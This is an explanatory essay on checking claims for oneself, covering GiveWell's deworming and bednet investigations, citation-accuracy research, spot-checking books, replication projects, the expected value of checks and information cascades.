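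GiveWell was suspicious partly because the figure seemed too good. It didn't fit what GiveWell knew about deworming, and another study's figure was $280. GiveWell corresponded for several months with six scholars connected with the estimate. A volunteer, Jonah Sinick, made his own estimate from the references they recommended and got a much higher cost. The scholars eventually sent the spreadsheet behind the published figure.

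It turned out that nearly all the benefit came from preventing one symptom of one infection, cognitive impairment due to roundworm. The spreadsheet implied that about 22% of children aged 5–14 in Latin America had this symptom. It also gave the symptom a disability weight of 0.463, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. Blindness has a weight of 0.6. GiveWell checked what this would mean for the 110 million children of that age in the region:

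0.22 × 110 million × 0.463 ≈ 11.2 million DALYs lost each year

The official estimate for all symptoms of roundworm in these children was only 31,000.

To find out what had gone wrong, GiveWell traced the numbers to a badly labelled table, and then to the unpublished paper that the table came from. It found three main errors:

- The table gave the number of children at risk of the symptom, of whom only 5% had it. The spreadsheet counted them all as having it, which made the symptom look 20 times as common as it was.
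- The spreadsheet applied the number of cases expected among a million children to a group of only 208,530. This overstated the rate by another factor of about 5.
- The disability weight belonged to a different symptom. The correct weight was 0.024. The mistake came from an official publication, and one of its authors, Colin Mathers, confirmed it.

GiveWell also found two errors about another worm, whipworm. Correcting all five errors raised the estimated cost from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times as much. The scholars who produced the estimate confirmed the major errors. GiveWell had already learned that the same report misplaced a decimal point in its figure for another kind of deworming, giving $3.36–$6.92 instead of $336–$692.

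GiveWell still considered deworming highly promising after the correction. It thought the corrected estimate of $326.43 was too pessimistic, partly because the calculation left out long-term effects. Including them brought the cost down to $138.28, and GiveWell's own best estimate was $30–$80.

GiveWell made mistakes too. When it first wrote to the spreadsheet's author, it had found only four of the five errors and had made substantial mistakes of its own about long-term effects. In a guest post for GiveWell (2013), David Barry reported a few more spreadsheet errors, including a smaller one in the same deworming spreadsheet. The Happier Lives Institute later examined GiveWell's own deworming model, which assumed that the economic benefits last for 40 years without declining, and found that this assumption conflicted with data from the main study GiveWell was using.

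GiveWell and Nick Beckstead disagreed about how much one bad figure should reduce trust in the rest of a report. GiveWell argued that any worm expert who checked the estimate independently would have caught the errors, so probably nobody had. It became much more reluctant to rely on any of the report's estimates that it couldn't check. Beckstead, commenting on the post, thought this went too far. His confidence that another highly rated estimate in the report wouldn't be off by a factor of 100 because of simple errors fell from perhaps 97% to 90%. GiveWell had picked a figure that already looked odd, which supports Beckstead's milder reaction.

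### A general procedure

Karnofsky doesn't set out a fixed series of steps, but the two cases suggest one:

1. State the claim precisely enough to check it. "Nets work" is too vague. "Handing out nets in Uganda prevents a death for about $5,000" is much better.
2. List the smaller claims that it depends on, including those that people usually take for granted.
3. Trace each of these to primary data, such as a trial, a survey or a spreadsheet, and find out how someone produced the numbers.
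4. Read the strongest opponents, and ask what you would expect to see if they were right.
5. Look for circular evidence by asking whether a figure would have come out the same if the claim were false.
6. Write down each doubt, roughly how much it matters, and what would resolve it.
7. Stop when the remaining doubts are unlikely to change your conclusion, or when nobody has the data to resolve them.

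GiveWell breaks down its claim about Uganda in this way. A net costs $4.25 to deliver, 63% of nets are in use, 1.8 people sleep under each one, and 17% of the population is under five. The cost of getting one more young child to sleep under a net is therefore:

$4.25 ÷ (0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17) ≈ $22

At that price, $1 million covers about 45,000 children. Each net gives about two years of effective protection, for a total of roughly 89,000 child-years. Without nets, malaria would kill about 0.64% of the children each year, and GiveWell estimates that sleeping under a net reduces this risk by 51%. Multiplying these numbers gives about 290 deaths prevented, or $3,400 per death prevented. The cost rises to about $5,000 after further adjustments, mainly for the chance that other funders would have paid for the nets.

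A breakdown like this shows where more checking would help most. GiveWell's range for how long a net lasts only moves its estimate between 12 and 18 times the value of giving people cash, while its range for the malaria death rate moves it between 8 and 21 times. An investigator with a spare week should probably spend it checking the death rate.

Critics can redo the same calculation with different numbers. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* reports that making most of its proposed changes at once would lower the estimated effect of nets by 29%. Even after that substantial reduction, nets could still be a very good use of money.

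Investigators can also mislead themselves by looking only for faults. Will Crouch, another commenter on the deworming post, pointed out that anyone who sets out to find problems will usually find some. He suggested comparing the number of problems found with the number expected, and searching equally hard for errors in the other direction. For example, once GiveWell had corrected the main mistakes, fixing one of the whipworm errors made deworming look better.

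When to stop investigating depends on what the answer is for. GiveWell found that more children would have had nets anyway than it had thought, which reduced its estimates by 20–25% but didn't change any of its grant decisions. In *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025), GiveWell explains a $96 million grant for nets while acknowledging "significant ITN research debt", meaning that it still had several unanswered questions. Someone who only wants to know whether nets save lives could have stopped much earlier.

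### What the bednet inquiry still takes on trust

After years of work, GiveWell still relies on other people for much of its case:

- The researchers who ran the trials have to have reported honestly what they did and found. GiveWell also hasn't assessed each trial for bias itself, and relies on Cochrane's reviewers for this.
- Families have to tell interviewers the truth about who slept under a net, and mothers have to remember their children's births and deaths correctly.
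- Manufacturers have to keep making nets of the same quality. PermaNet 2.0 nets, which make up about 20% of those GiveWell has funded, have come under suspicion in Papua New Guinea, where malaria has returned. GiveWell isn't convinced that worse nets are the main cause.
- AMF has to report accurately how many nets reach people. It hires a local firm to revisit a sample of households, so GiveWell has to trust that firm too.
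- Modellers have to make reasonable estimates of how many children die of malaria.

Readers of GiveWell's work also have to trust GiveWell, which can't publish some of its cost figures because AMF and another funder gave them in confidence. Karnofsky, the investigator, has to trust his own memory too. He remembers that he and his colleagues concluded that the insecticide accounts for most of the nets' effect, but not how they reached that conclusion.

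### How the work differs between fields

Karnofsky uses much the same method in medicine, nutrition and most of economics as he did for nets. Theoretical economics is different because the main evidence there is a mathematical argument. There he reads the paper, works through the mathematics with examples, and tries to identify which assumptions produce the result. He often has to read other papers to notice assumptions that the original doesn't mention.

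For analytic philosophy, Karnofsky gives the example of David Chalmers's book *The Conscious Mind*, which he says takes a layperson through more or less everything they need to consider its claims. He still recommends reading several philosophers who disagree and working out what is wrong with the arguments that seem weak. A philosopher may leave out the best objection, even though they can't fake a thought experiment the way a researcher can fake data.

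He hasn't done a minimal-trust investigation of a historical question, though he would like to. He would choose a debate about one event and read all the primary sources that either side cites. Historians can't rerun the event, so the investigator would also have to ask what each witness could have known and whether the surviving documents give a fair picture. He would also like to take an established finding in physics, such as Maxwell's equations, and ask what other interpretations people could have defended with the evidence available at the time.

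### Which kinds of claim hold up?

Karnofsky's investigations have given him a sense of which claims are usually accurate. He expects selection bias in most non-experimental studies, and he has come to distrust most claims about medicine and nutrition that rest on a biological mechanism, such as what a certain protein does. Researchers found many of the most successful drugs by trial and error, and didn't understand how they worked until long afterwards. He also thinks most claims that something is "proven" or "evidence-backed" are overstated, and that a single study almost never settles a question.

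The bednet inquiry fits these lessons quite well. Although GiveWell agreed that nets work, it was sceptical of a large analysis of survey data that found a protective effect, because people who sleep under nets probably differ from those who don't in ways the surveys missed. The obvious mechanism, a barrier between the mosquito and the sleeper, seems to explain only a minor part of the benefit. People who told GiveWell that nets were "extremely proven" were relying partly on circular estimates.

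Still, these lessons are impressions, and Karnofsky doesn't count how many claims of each kind he has checked or how many failed. His work at GiveWell may also have exposed him to unusually unreliable claims. GiveWell looks for exceptionally cost-effective programmes, and as one of its staff noted in the discussion of deworming, extreme estimates tend to contain larger errors. A claim that a programme is 100 times as good as the alternatives is therefore more likely to fail a check than a claim that it is slightly better, so his distrust may be too strong for more ordinary claims.

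## What can a quick check show about a source?

GiveWell spent years investigating bednets, but a reader who only wants to know how far to trust a book, paper or website can run a much quicker check. They can follow a citation to its origin, check a sample of claims, redo a calculation, or look up what other people say about the source. These checks reveal different faults. An author whose arithmetic is correct may still have misquoted a colleague, and a writer with a good reputation may have made a spreadsheet error.

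### Does the cited source support the claim?

Karnofsky bases his distrust of claims about what somebody said only on his own experience, but medical researchers have counted such errors. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources, where a quotation is any claim that a paper attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1–20.0%). They also estimate that 8.0% of all quotations had a serious error, which usually means that the source didn't support the claim at all.

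In a typical minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a serious one, authors stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. The 16.9% also includes cases where authors cited a review article instead of the original study, which some readers wouldn't call an error. Rates varied so much that a new study of this kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Error rates were only slightly lower in prestigious journals.

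Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put the total at 25.4%. The figure has fallen since then because the two reviewers changed how they counted quotations, not because authors have become more careful. When the reviewers applied the new method to the old studies, they got 17.0%, and they found no trend in accuracy for quotations from 1984 to 2022. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, still give 25.4%. Their citation is accurate, because the number is in the source they cite, but a reader would have to search for newer work to discover that the reviewers have since revised it.

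Liu and colleagues sort wrong citations into nine kinds. A changed number or a reversed finding is easy to spot once you have the source open. It is harder to notice that a writer has stretched a result about Twitter to cover all social media, or that the source supports only half of a sentence. A reader who stops after finding the right number in the source will miss these errors.

Some sources don't exist, because language models invent references and authors don't always notice. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched databases for 111 million references and counted how many more had no match than before language models were widely used. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, and 1.91% in a repository of social-science working papers. Peer review seems to catch few of them. About 85% of the unmatched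 references in the biology preprints they tracked were still there in the journal versions. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a separate count in *The Lancet*, in which Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

The rise is steep, but someone reading a medical paper is still much more likely to come across a real source that doesn't support the claim than a made-up one. Checking whether a source supports the claim is therefore more useful than checking whether it exists.

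### Spot-checking a book

A book can make hundreds of claims, and hardly anyone will check them all. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, tried to judge books by checking a few claims from each, which she calls an epistemic spot check. She explains in *How's That Epistemic Spot Check Project Coming?* that she began with quick investigations of a book's early claims, to avoid wasting time on books that would teach her wrong things. This worked well enough for catching obvious flaws. It may also have improved at least one book, since an author said on a podcast that reading her checks had made them write more carefully.

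How long a check takes depends on the claim. In *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019), Van Nostrand compares two claims about Rome. A web search quickly confirmed that the emperor Valerian spent his last years as a Persian prisoner. A search also seemed to confirm that nobody built bigger ships than the Romans until the fifteenth century, and she and three other people accepted this. At the last second she looked up Chinese ships, which had become bigger than Roman ones about a century before European ships did. She only thought of China because she already knew how advanced it was at the time.

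Other claims are too vague to check quickly. One book says that early modern Europe was more rational and less superstitious than other parts of the world. Van Nostrand thinks settling this would take at least several books, each of which would also need checking. Even a precise claim can take a long time to check. She once spent 10–20 hours on a single paragraph of a published paper.

Her most awkward result came from two books on the fall of the western Roman empire, Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* and Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*. Both passed almost flawlessly, although they give very different explanations and hardly discuss each other's. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book and 6 times in Ward-Perkins's, mostly where he dismisses it. An author can get every fact right and still leave out the evidence for a rival explanation. A spot check of one book won't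 reveal that omission, but reading a second book might.

Van Nostrand came to think that her checks had favoured claims that were easy to prove over claims that mattered. She now looks for "load-bearing" facts, the ones the author's argument depends on. Harper argues that Rome's best years coincided with unusually good weather, and he relies partly on evidence from ice cores. If the ice cores don't show what he thinks, his argument is much weaker, whereas a wrong date for a minor emperor would hardly affect it.

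### What can twenty claims tell you?

Suppose a reader picks 20 claims from a long book at random, and all of them hold. If a fraction p of the book's claims are wrong, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)²⁰. To find out how bad the book could still be, we can look for the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If a reader checks a sample of 20 claims and finds no errors, the source's error rate could still be about 14%. This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that at any higher rate, a sample with no errors would have been less than 5% likely. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives a close estimate of the bound, in this case 3/20, or 15%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 60 checks with no errors, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

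Now suppose that 2 of the 20 claims fail. The obvious estimate is 10%. A reader who had no idea beforehand, and treated every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a *uniform prior*), should expect slightly more:

(2 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) ≈ 0.136

This also comes to about 14%, but here 14% is the expected error rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. After a clean sample, 14% was close to the worst case, and the same formula gives an expected rate of 1/22, or about 4.5%.

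Most people check far fewer than 20 claims. If a medical paper misquotes its sources at the average rate of 16.9%, someone who looks up five random quotations will find nothing wrong about 40% of the time.

The arithmetic only works if the sample is random. Van Nostrand's early claims weren't a random sample, and an author may take more care over the first chapter than the tenth. Checkers also tend to pick claims that are easy to look up, which were often easy for the author to look up too. Picking claims that seem suspicious is a good way to find errors, as GiveWell did with deworming, but it makes the rest of the book look worse than it is. A simple remedy is to choose pages with a random-number generator and decide beforehand which claim on each page to check.

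The formula also holds only if the checker notices every error. If the checker misses half of them in a quick search, as could easily happen with claims like the one about Roman ships, the upper bound after 20 clean checks doubles to about 28%.

Counting all errors together creates another problem, because two misspelt names and two false conclusions would both count as 2 out of 20. A random sample can easily miss the claims that matter most. If a book makes 100 claims and its argument depends on 4 of them, the chance that a random sample of 20 includes none of the 4 is:

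(80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.40

It is better to check all the central claims and a random sample of the others, and to count the errors in each group separately. The sample then shows how careful the author is, and checking the central claims shows whether the argument holds.

### Redoing the calculation

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending often cited the paper. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and couldn't. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he saw that a formula had left out 5 of the 20 countries. In 2013, he and his professors Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published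 a corrected average, growth of 2.2% a year.

The famous spreadsheet error explained only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. The choice of data and weights mattered more. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out some early post-war years for three countries and given every country the same weight, regardless of how many high-debt years it had. New Zealand's figure came from one year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Its growth over all five of its high-debt years averaged 2.6%. The published average covered only seven countries, so correcting New Zealand's figure alone would have raised it by (2.6 + 7.6) ÷ 7, or about 1.5 percentage points.

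Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but denied that they had left out data selectively, and they defended their weighting. Recalculation exposed these choices, but it didn't show which weighting is best and couldn't settle whether debt slows growth. Even in Herndon's figures, countries with the most debt grew more slowly than countries with debt of 60–90% of GDP, whose growth averaged 3.2%. But slow growth can also push up debt as a share of GDP, so it may be a cause of high debt rather than a result.

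Herndon needed the original file, but sometimes a reader needs only the paper. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. A reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, which led İlter to repeat the audit. The new audit, reported in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. İlter's first program had read the citations from PDF files, garbling many of them and getting none from 16 of the papers. None of the citations it had marked as untraceable turned out to be fabricated.

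Nine of the 13 actual fabrications mixed details of a genuine work with invented authors and a changed title or journal. Two of these had the genuine work's identifier, so someone who clicked the link would have found a real paper. Automatically comparing authors' names flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

Eleven of the 13 were in two papers. In their much larger collection, Zhao and colleagues instead found many papers with a few unmatched references each. If errors are concentrated in a few papers, a reader who finds 20 clean references in one survey learns little about the next one.

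### Looking up the source

A reader can evaluate an unfamiliar website by studying the page or by looking elsewhere to find out who is behind it. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students often fell for features that are easy to fake, such as an official-looking logo. The fact checkers soon opened new tabs to search for information about the site, which Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*, and reached better conclusions in much less time.

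For example, a short search shows that the American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics. That doesn't make its claims false, but its name sounds like that of the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, so a reader could wrongly assume that most American paediatricians agree with it.

Fact checkers do this for a living, so their success doesn't show that other people can learn it quickly. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested this with high school students in an urban district. Teachers gave 271 students six one-hour lessons over three months, and the researchers compared them with 228 students in regular classes. The taught students improved significantly more at judging online content, with an effect size of 0.34, or about a third of a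 standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught student would do better than about 63% of the students in regular classes.

Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added similar lessons to an online university nutrition course. Only 3 of 87 students read laterally before the lessons, and 67 did afterwards. The change is large, but the study had no comparison group, and by then the students knew what their teachers were looking for.

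*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combines 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to assess sources, and gives the best overall estimate of how well such teaching works. In the 14 studies of lateral reading, the average effect was 0.55 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.35–0.75), enough to put the average taught person ahead of about 71% of the untaught. Results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from a modest negative effect to a very large positive one. Across all the methods, training changed how people searched (0.51) more than it improved their judgments of credibility (0.29), so people seem to learn the routine more easily than they learn to draw the right conclusion from it.

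Very short lessons have done less well. Martini, Floris and colleagues, in *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, ran an experiment with 2,288 Italian students, some of whom watched a 21-minute video on lateral reading. The video didn't significantly improve their ability to tell science from pseudoscience on Instagram. It seemed to help the students who looked things up, but few did. Another group watched a video on the tricks people use to spread misinformation, and trusted sound science less afterwards.

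*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a trial with 2,666 German adults. Training produced small improvements at first, not all of them statistically significant. Two weeks later, the researchers found no detectable difference between the trained groups and the control group, partly because all the groups had improved.

*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with 5,387 people. Some participants saw a pop-up with tips on lateral reading, and some were offered double pay for a correct answer. The money improved accuracy overall, so motivation is part of the problem. The pop-up helped only when people didn't already know the source, which makes sense, because looking up an unfamiliar source tells them the most.

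Lateral reading also depends on which sites the reader consults. Someone who distrusts newspapers, universities and Wikipedia will look up a website on other sites they already trust, and may end up more confident in a bad source. Levy makes the same objection to Goldman's criteria. Still, most readers aren't in that position, and a two-minute search is well worth their time.

### From the part you checked to the rest

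After any of these checks, the reader still has to decide what the result means for everything they didn't check. Karnofsky investigates a small part of a subject deeply, then trusts the people who reason well about that part when they discuss the rest. He has used this method in choosing scholars, hiring and management. It resembles Goldman's use of track records, except that Karnofsky judges the reasoning himself and doesn't have to wait to see whether predictions come true.

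How much a quick check shows depends on whether a writer's good judgment carries over to the claims left unchecked. Suppose half the writers on a subject get 95% of their claims right and the other half get 70% right. If a reader checks ten claims by one writer and all are right, the odds that this is one of the better writers are 0.95¹⁰ to 0.7¹⁰, or about 21 to 1. The reader can then expect about 94% of the writer's other claims to be right, provided the writer is equally good throughout the subject. If there is an even chance that accuracy on the checked claims is unrelated to accuracy on the rest, the figure falls to 88%, not much above the 82.5% expected before checking.

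Karnofsky warns that he can easily misunderstand the part he has studied, because he lacks an expert's context. He could also wrongly dismiss people who understand the subject very well but may never have looked closely at that part. So he prefers people who seem thoughtful, open-minded and responsive about the part he knows, rather than just looking for people who agree with him.

This is a sensible precaution, and it can lead to a very different verdict from the one you would reach by counting errors. İlter published a figure that was more than 100 times too high, but he took a reader's question seriously, withdrew the claim and explained in detail what had gone wrong. Reinhart and Rogoff sent their spreadsheet to a student they had never heard of. But responsiveness is easier to recognise than thoughtfulness. People tend to seem thoughtful when they agree with you, and Karnofsky doesn't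 say how he guards against this.

In a 2002 speech, the novelist Michael Crichton described the opposite mistake. You read a newspaper article on a subject you know well and see that the journalist has completely misunderstood it, perhaps even mixing up cause and effect. Then you turn the page and read the foreign news as if it were more reliable. Crichton said he called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and because a famous name made it sound more important.

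Crichton offered no evidence beyond his own experience, and specialists may count a harmless simplification as a blunder. Trusting the next article after finding errors in one isn't necessarily amnesia, because a newspaper has many writers and some subjects are harder to report than others. How much an error in one article should lower trust in another depends on how much the two have in common. If a reporter has confused cause and effect in a story about physics, that is a good reason to doubt the same reporter's story about diet. It is a weaker reason to doubt the paper's correspondent in Cairo, who works for the same editors but knows different things, and almost no reason to doubt the football scores.

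## How much checking is worth doing, and who should do it?

Whether a check is worth the effort depends partly on how often expert claims turn out to be wrong. The best-known estimate comes from the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers who reported in 2015 on their repeats of 100 published psychology studies. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) puts the share of results that held up at 36%, compared with 61% in experimental economics.

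Researchers have since run larger projects, which distinguish three kinds of check:

- *Rerunning* a study means doing the same analysis on the same data to see whether the numbers match.
- *Reanalysing* it means using the same data but making different, equally reasonable choices about how to analyse them.
- *Repeating* it means testing the same claim on new data, as the Open Science Collaboration did.

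The largest project is SCORE, in which 865 researchers examined claims from social-science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises it. The Institute for Replication, which recruits teams of researchers to check published studies, examined 110 economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023, all from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) reports the results.

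| Kind of check | SCORE | Institute for Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | 74% of 143 papers gave roughly the same result, and 54% exactly the same | 85% gave the same result |
| Reanalysing | 74% of new analyses led to the same conclusion | 72% of statistically significant results stayed significant in the same direction |
| Repeating | 49% of 164 papers held up | Not a main aim |

When a rerun fails, it is usually because data or code is missing. SCORE's researchers found data for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Where authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers gave roughly the same result. The rate fell to 38% where the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, found a similar pattern in political science. Of 384 papers, 133 had no files or only restricted data. Among the other 251, they reproduced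 all the main estimates for 237.

A successful rerun doesn't show that a result is right, because a program with a mistake produces the same wrong number every time. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have passed this test. An earlier version of the Institute for Replication's paper reported coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, even though more than 85% of the results were reproducible (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics*, 2024).

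Reanalysis tests the choices that authors made, such as which people to exclude. In SCORE, at least five analysts worked independently on each of 100 papers. Only 34% of their results were very close to the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion and 2% to the opposite one. Readers should therefore be much less sure of an effect's size than of its direction.

Repeating a study is the hardest test. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, counted a repeat as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Repeats succeeded for about half the papers, and the typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

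The other half were not necessarily false. Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results, and luck will have made some of those look bigger than they were. A new study may also differ from the old one in a way that matters. For example, someone who repeats a 2009 study that showed Americans a picture of President Obama has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and it ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions.

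SCORE's researchers found that the three kinds of check agree only weakly. A paper whose numbers match exactly when someone reruns the analysis may still fail when someone repeats the study.

### One finding or a settled consensus?

These projects tested individual findings, not conclusions a field has reached after decades of work, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. So they don't show that experts are wrong half the time about what they agree on.

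A single successful repeat can make a finding much more likely to be real. Suppose half of all new findings of some kind are real, so the odds are 1 to 1. Another team repeats one of them, with a 99% chance of detecting the effect if it is real and a 2.5% chance of getting a significant result in the right direction by luck if it is not. If the repeat succeeds, the odds rise to 0.99 ÷ 0.025, or about 40 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. Even if the real effect is so small that the team had only a 50% chance of detecting it, a successful repeat raises the probability to 95%.

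This only accounts for luck. If both teams used the same misleading questionnaire, the second result adds much less. A strong consensus usually rests on several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses, as the case against smoking does. A claim that one team has made and many others have cited is still a single finding, though it may look just as well established.

### What does a check cost?

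The Institute for Replication's teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper. Researchers publish about three million papers a year, according to the Institute for Progress. At that pace, checking one year's papers would take one team 39 million working days, or 156,000 years. Repeating laboratory experiments takes far more time and money. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites a cancer biology project that spent an average of $52,574 and 197 weeks on each paper it repeated.

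AI systems have made it much less work to rerun and reanalyse studies. In 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues gave 103 teams seven hours to rerun published results (*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, 2026). Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT succeeded 37% of the time, while teams without AI succeeded 94% of the time. Newer systems do much better. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested two of them on 54 papers (*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Code got 93% of the individual tasks right, and every task right for 78% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62% and 36%.

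In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents only the data and a description of the methods, not the original code. The three best agents matched the published direction of an effect 85–91% of the time. Xu and Yang's automated reruns typically took less than ten minutes per paper.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse ten papers, for tens of dollars per paper. The agents listed the choices open to the original authors, rated which were valid, and ran the valid combinations. For two papers, the published result did not stay significant in any of these combinations. But in three papers the agents also rated the authors' main choice invalid. If their ratings were too strict, some of these failures are false alarms, and nobody yet knows how many.

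### When is a check worth it?

A false alarm can be expensive, because someone may abandon a belief that was true. The expected value of a check therefore has three parts:

value = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M − c

Here:

- p is the chance that the belief is wrong
- d is the chance that the check detects the error if there is one
- L is the loss avoided by detecting it
- f is the chance of a false alarm if the belief is right
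- M is the loss caused by a false alarm
- c is the cost of the work.

Suppose a donor is about to give $1 million to a charity and pays someone $5,000 to check its main claim first. There is a 20% chance that the claim is wrong, and the investigator would notice half the time. If the claim is wrong, moving the money elsewhere would do $500,000 more good. If it is right, moving the money would do $500,000 less good. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the check is worth:

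0.2 × 0.5 × $500,000 − 0.8 × 0.05 × $500,000 − $5,000 = $25,000

With a false-alarm rate of 20%, it is worth:

0.2 × 0.5 × $500,000 − 0.8 × 0.2 × $500,000 − $5,000 = −$35,000

The second investigator works as hard and catches as many real errors as the first, but leaves the donor worse off than if no one had investigated. The check breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 11%.

Lower costs don't solve this problem. If an AI system did the work for $50, the good check would be worth $29,950, and the bad one would still lose $30,050. For a decision this large, the donor should care much more about the investigator's accuracy than about the fee.

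The donor could limit the damage if they knew how good the investigator was. When the second investigator reports a problem, the claim is wrong only 38% of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.26), so the donor would do better to ignore the report and lose only the $5,000. But people who investigate for themselves rarely know their false-alarm rate. Someone who wrongly decides that a charity is no good will probably give elsewhere and never discover the mistake.

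The Institute for Replication's results show how hard this is to measure. Fewer findings survived when its more experienced teams reanalyzed them. Brodeur and colleagues plausibly suggest that experience helps people spot fragile results, but experienced teams might also have tried harsher tests, which can produce more false alarms. The institute warns its teams against *reverse specification searching*, in which a checker tries many analyses and reports the ones that make a result disappear.

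The value of a check also depends heavily on how likely the claim was to be wrong in the first place. Here is the same grant with different starting points:

| Chance that the claim is wrong | Value with 5% false alarms | Value with 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$27,250 | −$101,500 |
| 20% | $25,000 | −$35,000 |
| 50% | $107,500 | $70,000 |

So even a mediocre investigator can do some good by checking a surprising new finding, while a good one can do harm by second-guessing a settled claim and acting on the result. It helps to know which findings are doubtful, and people are fairly good at judging this. In SCORE, two groups of forecasters predicted whether findings would hold up when repeated, and were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures. Always guessing "no" would have been right about half the time. None of SCORE's three automated forecasting methods worked consistently.

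The formula leaves out the benefits Karnofsky cares about most: a better sense of whom to trust and a reminder of how much work understanding takes. These could justify an investigation that wouldn't be worth doing just to check the claim. They may even be a reason to practise on a settled claim, as long as you don't act on the answer. If you conclude that the experts are wrong about something they have tested for decades, you have probably learned something about how often you find errors that aren't there.

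Karnofsky's belief in brushing his teeth is a good example of a belief that isn't worth checking. Brushing for four minutes a day takes about 24 hours a year, so someone with forty years ahead of them would save nearly 1,000 hours if they learned that it was useless and stopped. But if there is a 1% chance that it is useless, and a 50% chance that an investigation would reveal this, the expected saving is only about five hours. A careful investigation could easily take 100 hours, and if it wrongly concluded that brushing was useless, they could lose their teeth.

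### When everyone defers

Some checks are worth doing for a group but not for any one member alone. Suppose the $1 million came from 10,000 donors who gave $100 each. Before subtracting the cost of the work, the good investigator's check is worth $30,000 to them together, but only $3 to each. No donor would spend an evening on it for $3, let alone pay $5,000. The check won't happen unless the donors share the cost or someone checks on everyone's behalf, as GiveWell does for its readers.

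Deference can also hide evidence that people already have. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens in a model of information cascades. Imagine doctors who decide one after another whether to prescribe a new drug. At the start, it is equally likely to work or not. Each doctor has some private evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time, and can see what earlier doctors chose but not why. A doctor who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own. Suppose the drug is in fact useless:

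1. Anna's evidence happens to be misleading, so she prescribes the drug.
2. Ben's evidence is misleading too, so he also prescribes it.
3. Carla's evidence correctly suggests that the drug is useless. But she can tell that Anna and Ben both had favourable evidence. The odds that the drug works are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, a probability of 70%, so she prescribes it.
4. Dev's evidence is also correct. He realises that Carla would have prescribed the drug whatever her evidence was, so her choice tells him nothing. That leaves him exactly where Carla was, and he prescribes it as well.

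Every later doctor is in the same position. They all reason correctly, and thousands of them may have evidence that the drug is useless, but that evidence doesn't affect what anyone does.

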